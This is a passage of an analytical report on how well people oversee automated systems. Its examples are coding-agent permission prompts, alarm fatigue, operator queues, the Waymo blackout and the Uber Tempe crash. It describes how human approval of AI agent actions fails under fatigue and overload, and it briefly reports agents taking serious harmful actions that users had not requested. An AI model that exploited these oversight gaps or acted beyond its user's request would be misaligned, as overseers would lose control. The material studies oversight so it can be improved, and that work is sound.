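False alarms do not always have this effect. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined almost 500 alerts from actual operations, each warning air traffic controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Nearly half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no sign that they ignored true alerts or responded to them later. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert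 sounded.

The controllers could judge the danger from their radar display without relying on the alert. This may explain why they coped with false alerts better than the laboratory participants did, although controllers are also highly trained and know that a mistake could kill people. A programmer reviewing an approval request often has only its text to judge by.

### Hospital alarms and prescribing warnings

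Hospitals have studied the problem for longer than software companies. Patient monitors sound an alarm when a reading such as heart rate or blood oxygen crosses a limit. A systematic review by Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016) found that the share of these alarms requiring action ranged from less than 1% to 36% across the hospital settings studied.

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on every monitor alarm recorded in five intensive care units over 31 days. The units averaged 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse with two patients would hear between two and three every ten minutes, well below the usual threshold for an alarm flood. The researchers checked more than 12,000 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false.

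Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses caring for patients at a children's hospital to see how alarms that needed no action affected them. These made up about 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward. The more of these unnecessary alarms a nurse had received in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next alarm. The nurses with the most alarms may have been the busiest, so the study can't show that unnecessary alarms caused the delay.

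Warnings in electronic prescribing systems resemble an agent's approval requests. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn of an allergy, an excessive dose or an interaction with another drug, and the doctor has to change the order or override the warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues' review of studies of such systems, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), reports override rates between 46% and 96%.

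A doctor can be right to override an alert. The patient may have taken the two drugs together for years under supervision, or the recorded "allergy" may have been an upset stomach. It is fairer to judge an override by the doctor's reasons at the time than by the outcome, because patients often come to no harm after a careless override and are sometimes harmed despite a careful one. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that assessors judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%.

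An override rate alone doesn't show whether the overrides were appropriate. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) analysed about 157,000 warnings. Doctors overrode 77% of allergy warnings and 78% of warnings about patients with poor kidney function. Reviewers who checked a sample of the records considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides.

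In a study of intensive care by Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018), reviewers judged 82% of overrides appropriate. Actual or potential drug injuries followed about 3 in 100 of the appropriate overrides, compared with 16 or 17 in 100 of the inappropriate ones.

Even skipping a check can be reasonable. Let *q* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *d* the chance that a careful check catches the danger, *L* the loss this would prevent, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays on average if

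*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous and a check takes 30 seconds, a programmer spends 8 hours and 20 minutes on checks for each dangerous request. Even if every check works, checking is worthwhile only if the loss it prevents would outweigh that time. A damaged scratch file wouldn't, but a deleted customer database easily could. If requests explain so little that checks catch only half of the dangers, the loss has to be twice as large to justify checking. The person who saves 30 seconds by skipping a check may not be the one who bears the loss, especially in a hospital.

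### Approval rates for coding agents

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Individual users may have become less careful, but the agent may instead have made fewer bad requests. The people still using manual approval may also have been a different group, since Anthropic had introduced its automatic reviewer between the two reports.

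A high approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. People who approve 97% refuse more often than that because they also refuse commands that are wasteful or based on a misunderstanding of the task. Two programmers who each refuse 30 requests in 1,000 have the same approval rate, even if only one of them catches the dangerous request.

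Other evidence does suggest that people find the prompts a poor use of their time. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These users are no longer reviewing the commands, though they may have thought carefully about the risk.

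Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its approval requests with the same care. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type this way, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers can still inspect the code afterwards, but a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in it.

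Developers who knew about the risks were not more cautious. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. On this evidence, telling programmers to be careful is unlikely to solve the problem.

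### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Researchers can measure whether people notice dangerous requests only if they know which requests are dangerous, so an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 used a planted one. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not that it was interested in their approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

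The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic reviewer, an AI model that allows or blocks each action, and it blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that it had allowed. These figures are enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
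| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed, compared with 15% of those that the reviewer blocked. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% for the reviewer alone to 89.6%. With these commands and testers, having a person check everything in this way added very little protection.

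Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue. But testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start, when they had little time to form a habit in that session. They may have brought the habit from earlier work, failed to understand the command, or decided that nothing in a test environment could matter.

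### How far the result can be trusted

With more than 1,000 testers, the 13.6% figure has a margin of sampling error of only about two percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether the testers behaved as programmers do at work. They had no project of their own to lose, and they may have assumed that the vendor had made the environment safe. It is also unclear how many were programmers. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in the caption of its chart, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces.

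Two smaller experiments found that people catch far more when dangerous requests are common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant as it handled email and travel. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested several designs of approval prompt, including an ordinary one with a short description of the action. The results for people who had to approve every action were:

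| Experiment | People | Requests each | Requests to refuse | Correctly refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | varied | 1 | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 | 18 | 7 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 | 12 | 6 | 45.0% |

The pattern fits the idea that people look harder when they expect to find something, but the experiments also differed in their tasks, their participants and what counted as a bad request. Yan's participants were supposed to refuse anything beyond the assigned task, but 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they were happy for it to do so.

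Hossain and colleagues also show that fatigue is only part of the problem. Their participants made just 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests, and still approved 55% of the unsafe ones with the ordinary prompt. They approved 32.5% when the prompt included the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps, and 24.2% when it also showed the combined effect of those steps, although the difference between these last two figures could be due to chance. The median decision took 33 seconds with the fullest display and 16 with the ordinary prompt. People can spend 33 seconds on each request when there are 12, but perhaps not when there are hundreds.

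Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to support its decision to make the automatic reviewer the default. This doesn't invalidate the figures, but the choice of commands matters, because a set that closely matched the reviewer's rules would favour the reviewer. In March, Anthropic had tested an earlier version of the reviewer on 52 risky actions that its agent had attempted in real sessions. That version missed 17% of them, compared with 11% in the experiment. The August article also doesn't report how often the testers or the reviewer blocked harmless commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would catch every risky command, though the earlier version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions in the March test.

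Anthropic's evidence from real work supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, where serious harm was more likely anyway.

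In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to its reviewer was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and in August it still recommended that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment compares the reviewer with the checking testers did in practice. Willison agreed that constant approval requests do not keep people safe, but he pointed out that the reviewer had still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

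### What an independent replication would need

A replication should use working programmers who don't know that the study is about security. They should work on their own projects, or on copies realistic enough that they care about the outcome. *Are You Sure?* (2026) describes a platform for observing what people do when an agent deceives them during a realistic task. A replication could also keep Anthropic's safeguard of changing only the text of the prompt, so that nothing dangerous would run.

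People outside the company should choose the commands and publish them. Some should be obviously destructive, and others dangerous only in context, such as deleting a branch that colleagues share. The study should also count how often the human reviewers and the automatic reviewer each refuse harmless commands.

To measure fatigue, the researchers would have to show the dangerous prompt at a random point. Otherwise, the participants who reach 50 prompts may simply be the ones who click fastest. Testing about 100 participants early and 100 late would be enough to detect a fall from 17% to 5% in four studies out of five. Straight after the dangerous prompt, each participant should explain what the command would have done. Participants who can't recall the command probably didn't read it, and a shorter queue of requests might help them. It wouldn't help those who recall the command but think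 it was harmless, because they didn't understand it.

### Asking fewer and larger questions

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before starting work. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for individual requests. The same people evidently can reject an agent's proposals when they are reviewing a whole plan.

A plan is easier to judge than a shell command because it describes a goal that the user understands better. It also arrives before the work begins, so refusing it wastes little. Plans are rare enough that each can get proper attention. A programmer who spends 5 seconds on each of 100 requests uses 500 seconds, which is enough time to spend five minutes on a plan and 40 seconds on each of five risky actions.

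But the 39% shows only that users engage with plans, not that they notice the dangerous ones. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have just thought of something to add, and a reasonable person would want to change plans more often than single commands. Researchers could insert a harmful step into a plan and measure how often users catch it, as Anthropic did with individual prompts.

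Yan's experiment gives a reason for caution about asking less often, because people who received fewer requests were not stricter. One group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each category, they could always allow the action, never allow it or have the assistant ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most of the decisions until the assistant was about to act. This group answered an average of 11 requests, compared with 18 in the group that reviewed each action individually, but approved 67% of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the other group. The comparison is imperfect because the rules determined which requests each person saw.

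A plan also can't cover what its author didn't foresee, so an unexpected destructive action needs its own approval request. Developers seem to want such requests. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to stop when their instructions were ambiguous.

An agent that repeatedly requests approval should not treat past approvals as permission to stop asking. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. Software that learned its rules from a tired user's answers would keep approving the kinds of requests that the user had approved without reading.

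## How many requests one operator can answer

Even an operator who reads every request carefully can fall behind. Whether this happens depends on how many requests arrive each minute (λ), how many minutes each one takes to answer (*s*) and how many operators share the work (*c*). Together these give the load, the fraction of the operators' time that the requests take up:

load = λ*s* / *c*.

The programmer who answers a 15-second request every two minutes has a load of one-eighth (0.5 requests per minute × 0.25 minutes per request / 1 operator). Above a load of 1, requests arrive faster than the operators can answer them, and a backlog builds up.

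### How a backlog grows

In an invented example, a pool of 70 operators answers requests from a fleet of driverless cars. Each answer takes 30 seconds, so the pool can handle 140 requests a minute. On an ordinary afternoon 70 requests arrive each minute, and the load is 0.5. Then an event in the city raises the rate to 300 a minute.

The load is now 2.1, and the backlog grows by 160 requests a minute. After ten minutes, 1,600 requests are waiting. At 140 answers a minute, a new request waits about 11 minutes.

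The delays also outlast the surge. If the rate drops back to 70 requests a minute, the operators have spare capacity of 70 a minute and need 23 minutes to clear the backlog. If the normal rate had been 112, a load of 0.8, they would need 57 minutes. A company that keeps its operators busy nearly all the time saves money when demand is normal, but it takes longer to recover after a surge.

This calculation overstates the backlog in one way, because a car waiting for an answer usually doesn't send a second request. The backlog therefore can't exceed the number of cars. New requests arrive more slowly as more cars stop to wait, and the queue eventually stops growing only because the cars are no longer driving.

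Requests can also wait when the load is below 1, because several may arrive at once by chance. For a single operator, if requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait as

wait = *s* × load / (1 − load).

With one operator and 30-second answers, the average wait is 30 seconds at a load of 0.5 and four and a half minutes at 0.9. If 70 operators share one queue at a load of 0.9, the average wait is only one or two seconds, because at least one of them is usually free. But the managers of such a large pool get little warning of overload, since waits are negligible at a load of 0.9 and grow at 1.1 for as long as the surge lasts.

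### Machines per operator

Robotics researchers use a related measure called fan-out, the number of machines that one operator can look after. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a machine works usefully without attention, and the interaction time, which is how long the operator then needs to get it going again:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If each robot works alone for ten minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is 11, because ten robots can keep working while the operator helps the other one. Each robot takes up one minute in every 11, so 11 robots keep the operator busy all the time, which is a load of 1. The formula therefore gives an upper limit, which an operator could reach only if the robots needed help strictly in turn. The interaction time also has to include the time the operator spends working out what the robot was doing, which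 is easy to leave out.

If engineers double the neglect time to 20 minutes, the fan-out rises to 21. The operator still answers about 60 requests an hour but must keep track of nearly twice as many robots, so will probably know less about each one.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, employs remote assistants who answer requests from its cars. They don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If each request took 30 seconds, one assistant could serve 43 cars only if each car ran for 21 minutes between requests. The real requirement is lower, since some cars are always parked or charging.

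Another way to judge the staffing is by the assistants' time available for each ride. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 705,600 minutes a week. Waymo's cars give about 400,000 rides a week, which leaves about a minute and three-quarters per ride. This looks generous, since most requests take only seconds.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. But in some cases a car also sends an assistant a request to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer.

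In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had no notable trouble with the dark signals during the first hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual number and the assistants took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

The cars could usually handle dark traffic signals. They crossed more than 7,000 that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's first detailed account of the outage. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

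Accounts of the number of stalled cars conflict. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops. Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car needed outside help to proceed. Only 829 of its cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so they averaged nearly two stops each. A Waymo spokesperson gave The Voice of San Francisco a similar number of cars.

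Some of the stops were due to congestion or other drivers rather than dark signals, and Waymo noted that it could not always tell whether a car had needed help. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars, some of which had already parked out of the way of traffic. SFCTA reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with 4% of 1,593 stops, or about 64.

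*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) contains the city's records of the evening. A dispatcher sent out an ambulance at 5:14 p.m., and a disabled Waymo car blocked it. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 about that car and was still on hold ten minutes later.

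The hotline was a second queue, and the blackout overloaded it too. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes.

The backlog can't explain every obstruction. A Waymo car was already blocking the street when firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge in requests. But reports of problems with driverless cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended its service. Cars already on the road still had to cross dark intersections to finish their trips or find somewhere to park. SFMTA found 42 reported incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

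Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. This seems only partly right, because although Waymo could have called the cars in sooner, the software made them wait for confirmation. Waymo has since changed the software.

The way Waymo sorted its requests may have lengthened the delays. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated that a poor system for ranking and assigning requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of assistants would by itself. Smith also noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. In a line of stopped cars, the second can't move until the first does, so assistants who answer requests in order of arrival may spend time on cars that are still blocked.

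### Requests that arrive together

The hypothetical pool of 70 operators could handle 140 requests a minute, twice the normal rate of 70. If the cars' requests had unrelated causes, the number per minute would typically vary by about √70, or eight. A minute with 100 requests would be rare, and one with 140 would practically never occur. A manager who looked only at ordinary days might conclude that the company had too many operators.

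A blackout causes hundreds of cars to send requests at the same time for the same reason. If 800 cars each sent a request every 2 minutes and 40 seconds, they would produce the 300 requests a minute in the example. The company would need 150 operators to keep up, and more than half of them would have nothing to do on almost all other days of the year.

Seven companies, including the driverless truck operator Aurora (2026), answered Senator Edward Markey's questions about remote assistance. Waymo told the senator that it plans its staffing by city, time of day and expected trips. It can plan this way for a busy Friday evening, but not for a substation fire, which it can't predict.

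Waymo also told the senator that its cars settle the vast majority of their requests themselves before an assistant answers. At the dark signals, cars that had asked for confirmation waited for it, so the assistants' work could have increased by more than the number of requests did. If assistants normally answer one request in five and then have to answer all of them, their work increases fivefold even if the number of requests stays the same.

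Nobody outside Waymo can check how close its assistants normally are to their limit. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. The figure of 70 assistants dates from two months after the blackout, and each assistant can answer only the kinds of request that Waymo has certified them for. Far fewer may have been available to confirm a dark signal that evening.

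The blackout also made each minute of delay more dangerous, because the cars were blocking streets when ambulances and fire engines needed them more than usual. San Francisco's 911 operators received 3,978 calls that day, 43% more than average.

Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, and it can also mark an area as blacked out. A Waymo manager told a city hearing that cars in a marked area no longer need to contact an assistant about dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). One decision about a whole district replaces hundreds of decisions about single intersections. This should work well in the next blackout, but an earthquake could put the cars in a situation that nobody has prepared for.

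Other measures work whatever the cause. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and can bring in more of them, move work to another centre or reduce the number of cars available for rides. Reducing the number of available cars limits new requests but doesn't immediately help cars already in traffic. Aurora designs its trucks to pull over safely if nobody answers.

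AI agents can send related requests too. If a programmer has ten agents working on different tasks and their shared server goes down, all ten may stop and ask what to do. Reviewing the agents' usual requests one at a time would not prepare the programmer for this. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) include oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures they examine.

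### When a request is worth its cost

The load formula does not distinguish careless answers from careful ones. The 70 operators facing 300 requests a minute could reduce their load to 1 by spending 14 seconds on each request instead of 30. The backlog would stop growing, but the answers might be worse.

A wrong answer can do more harm than a late one. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. Waymo's cars are supposed to reject unsafe advice, but this one acted on it. Nothing in the account suggests that the assistant was rushed.

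A machine should therefore ask only when the answer is likely to be worth the attention it takes. The test is the one for whether a programmer's check pays. With *p* as the probability that an action causes a loss *L*, *d* as the chance that the operator catches it and *a* as the cost of the operator's attention, asking is better when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *a*.

But the designer of the machine has to take more into account than the programmer does. The designer's rule determines how many requests the operator gets, and each one may reduce the attention that later requests receive. Suppose that each extra request lowers the chance of catching a later danger by *f*, and that *R* is the total expected loss from all the later actions that the operator will review that day. The rule becomes

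*p* × *L* × *d* > *a* + *fR*.

For example, early in the day an agent asks to take an action that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10,000 loss. The operator would catch the danger 80% of the time, so the request is worth $8. Reading it takes 30 seconds, which costs 50 cents at $60 an hour. There will be 200 more requests that day, each about an action with an expected loss of $10, so *R* is $2,000. If each request lowers the operator's chance of catching later dangers by 0.2 percentage points, this one adds $4 in expected losses. The full cost of asking is $4.50, which is nine times the cost of the operator's time but still less than the $8 the request is worth.

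If the action carried half the risk, the request would be worth only $4. The simple rule would refer the action to the operator, but the fuller rule would not. If the same action came up at the very end of the day, however, the agent should ask. By then the operator catches only 40% of dangers, so the request is worth $2, but it costs only 50 cents because there are no later requests whose value it could reduce.

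A backlog similarly makes each new request for an operator's attention more disruptive, because it delays the requests behind it. When a Waymo car asked for confirmation at a dark traffic signal at noon, an assistant could answer promptly and the request caused little delay. At 5:30 p.m., the same request made other cars wait longer. A machine that always asks when risk exceeds a fixed level does not account for the backlog.

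The rule also shows when asking is useless. If a request explains so little that the operator has almost no chance of recognising the danger, *d* is close to zero, and no loss is large enough to justify asking. The designer then has to improve the request or prevent the action another way.

The hardest quantities to estimate are *p* and *L*, especially in situations that nobody foresaw. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model judge 125 possible actions by a coding agent while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one 45. Real people might agree more or less, but the result shows how much the number of requests can depend on whose idea of risk a designer adopts.

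### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

Turan used the same 125 actions to simulate how safety changes as a reviewer's attention declines. Turan had labelled 42 of the actions safe and the other 83 dangerous, meaning they needed approval or blocking. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold went ahead automatically, and those at or above it went to the simulated reviewer.

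The reviewer catches every danger among the first *C* requests, where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. Each request after that lowers the chance of catching a danger by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 80% at the 35th request, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th on.

Dangerous actions can get through in two ways. The system may allow them without asking, or the tired reviewer may approve them. Turan varied the threshold to find the proportion of referrals that let the fewest dangers through:

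| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to refer | Dangers let through at the best share | Dangers let through if all actions are referred |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Referring only the riskiest 80 actions (64%) to a reviewer with a capacity of 25 let through about 35 of the 83 dangers (42%). Referring every action let through about 47 (57%).

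This happens because the reviewer's average attention falls faster than the extra referrals add dangerous actions. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue, the formula gives the reviewer an average chance of catching each one of about 65% over 80 requests and 48% over 125, a drop of about a quarter. The first 80 referrals already included most of the dangerous actions, so referring another 45 actions could not make up for this drop.

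Turan also calculated the best threshold for a reviewer who never tires, treating letting through an action that needed blocking as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The best policy was then to refer almost everything. The case for referring less therefore comes entirely from the decline in attention. Turan acknowledges that the shape of that decline is assumed, not measured in real people, and that the result follows directly from the assumption.

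The 64% figure is also not a useful target for a real system. Two-thirds of the actions in the test set were dangerous because Turan chose difficult cases. Where 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a system that estimates risk reasonably well could refer a far smaller share of actions and still include most of the dangerous ones.

The simulation also keeps the number of reviewers fixed. If two fresh reviewers with a capacity of 25 split all 125 requests, and the dangers are again spread evenly, the same formula implies that they would miss about 23% of the dangers, compared with 42% for one reviewer at the best threshold. In Turan's model, then, adding a second reviewer improves safety more than referring fewer actions does, but it doubles the staff.

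Real reviewers may not start out as attentive as the simulated one. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, they approved most of the dangerous commands even near the beginning. If reviewers miss most dangers from the start and get only slightly worse, sending them fewer requests will achieve little, and the designer should first make the requests easier to understand. If they start out careful and decline as steeply as Turan assumed, limiting the number of requests matters much more. Turan proposes a study to measure the decline in real reviewers.

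## Passive monitoring and sudden takeover

Many designers spare the operator a stream of requests by letting the machine run while the operator only watches. When something goes wrong, the operator has to notice and take control, a moment called takeover. Airline pilots work this way with the autopilot on, and so do programmers who let an agent run with its approval prompts switched off.

Monitoring an automated machine is harder than it looks. The operator must be able to spot an unusual fault and do by hand what the machine normally does, but rarely gets to use either skill.

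### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in 1983 why this arrangement tends to fail. Her argument has five main premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator the ones they could not work out how to automate.
2. People cannot keep watching effectively for events that hardly ever happen.
3. Skills and knowledge fade without use.
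4. A person who is not controlling a process knows little about its current state.
5. Takeover comes when something is already wrong, so the task is harder than usual.

The operator will therefore probably notice the fault late, and then face an unusually difficult task with rusty skills and an incomplete picture of the situation. Better automation makes this worse, because faults become rarer and the operator gets even less practice.

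The loss of skill affects manual control as well as memory. When experienced operators change a setting, they make few adjustments and the plant moves smoothly to its new level. Beginners overcorrect, and the output swings back and forth around the target. An operator who has only watched the plant for years may control it like a beginner again. If the output swings after they take over, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they overcorrected.

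People learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they most easily recall what they use often. The operators of the first automated plants had previously run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that those plants relied on skills that later operators would never acquire.

Operators who controlled plants manually might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over suddenly has no time for this and has to act before understanding what the plant is doing.

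Operators also have trouble checking the computer's decisions. A company installs automatic control because it makes decisions faster or better than a person can, so the operator can judge only whether those decisions look broadly acceptable. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

How far the argument applies depends on how much time there is to respond to a fault and whether the process can be stopped. If shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge wrote, the machine should do it automatically, and no one has to take over. If the process can be left alone for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening. If a failure does its damage within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. She thought that if no reliable automatic response was available and the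 consequences of failure were unacceptable, the process should not be built. An aircraft in flight is a hard case because the crew can't switch it off.

The argument is also weaker for unreliable machines. An operator who deals with alarms all day gets plenty of practice, so the most reliable machines may need the greatest investment in operator training.

### Vigilance, complacency and situation awareness

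Vigilance decline means that a person becomes less able to detect rare signals the longer they keep watch. Complacency means checking an automatic system less than its reliability warrants. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next.

An operator watching the level in a tank could fail in three ways. After an hour of staring at the gauge, the operator may miss a brief jump, which is vigilance decline. Another operator may miss the same jump through complacency, doing paperwork because the controller has never failed. A third may pay attention and read the gauge correctly but lack situation awareness, not realising that the controller is masking a leak.

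A missed fault doesn't prove complacency, because the definition of complacency requires a standard for how often the operator should have looked. If a controller fails once in ten years and each failure takes an hour to do harm, a glance every half-hour is enough.

The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied vigilance for Britain's Royal Air Force during the Second World War, when radar operators hunting submarines seemed to miss targets as their watch wore on. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he described a test in which a pointer moved one small step each second around a blank dial. Twelve times every half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped twice the usual distance, and the participant had to press a key. People missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three. When they alternated half an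 hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance held up.

Mackworth's participants knew that signals would come, and they got 24 an hour. The operator of a reliable plant might wait years for a particular fault, and would probably be worse at noticing it.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, distinguished complacency from tired attention. Participants in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. For some participants, the system consistently corrected either 14 or 9 of every 16 malfunctions. For the others, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. Participants with the varying system caught 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 33% for those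 with the constant one.

When participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the malfunctions. They could evidently see the failures, but with other work to do they looked less often at a system that behaved consistently. A rest break would not have solved this. The automation in the experiment was far less reliable than anything a company would sell, missing at least one malfunction in eight, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who go months without seeing a failure.

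Active control itself seems to help people notice faults. In an experiment by Wickens and Kessel, people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic controller. Barry Strauch, retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, recalls the experiment in a 2017 tribute to Bainbridge.

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) examined how people make decisions after automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions with a computer program whose role ranged from offering advice to deciding everything itself. Then the program failed, and they had to decide alone. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide and had understood the situation less well before the failure. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to participants passively receiving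 information instead of actively working through it.

*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving (2014)*, a review of driving studies, found that drivers who turned to non-driving tasks had poorer situation awareness with automation than in manual driving. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car in front, but the driver still has to attend to the road. In a highly automated car, the driver can stop doing so.

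### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if needed. According to the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict her path correctly. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

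The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. That left braking to the operator, who had been looking down at a television programme on a phone. The operator looked up about a second before the crash and braked only after it.

At 43 miles an hour, the car would have covered about 350 feet in 5.6 seconds. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard could have stopped in about 190 feet. A person might not have seen Herzberg in the dark as early as the sensors did, but the investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

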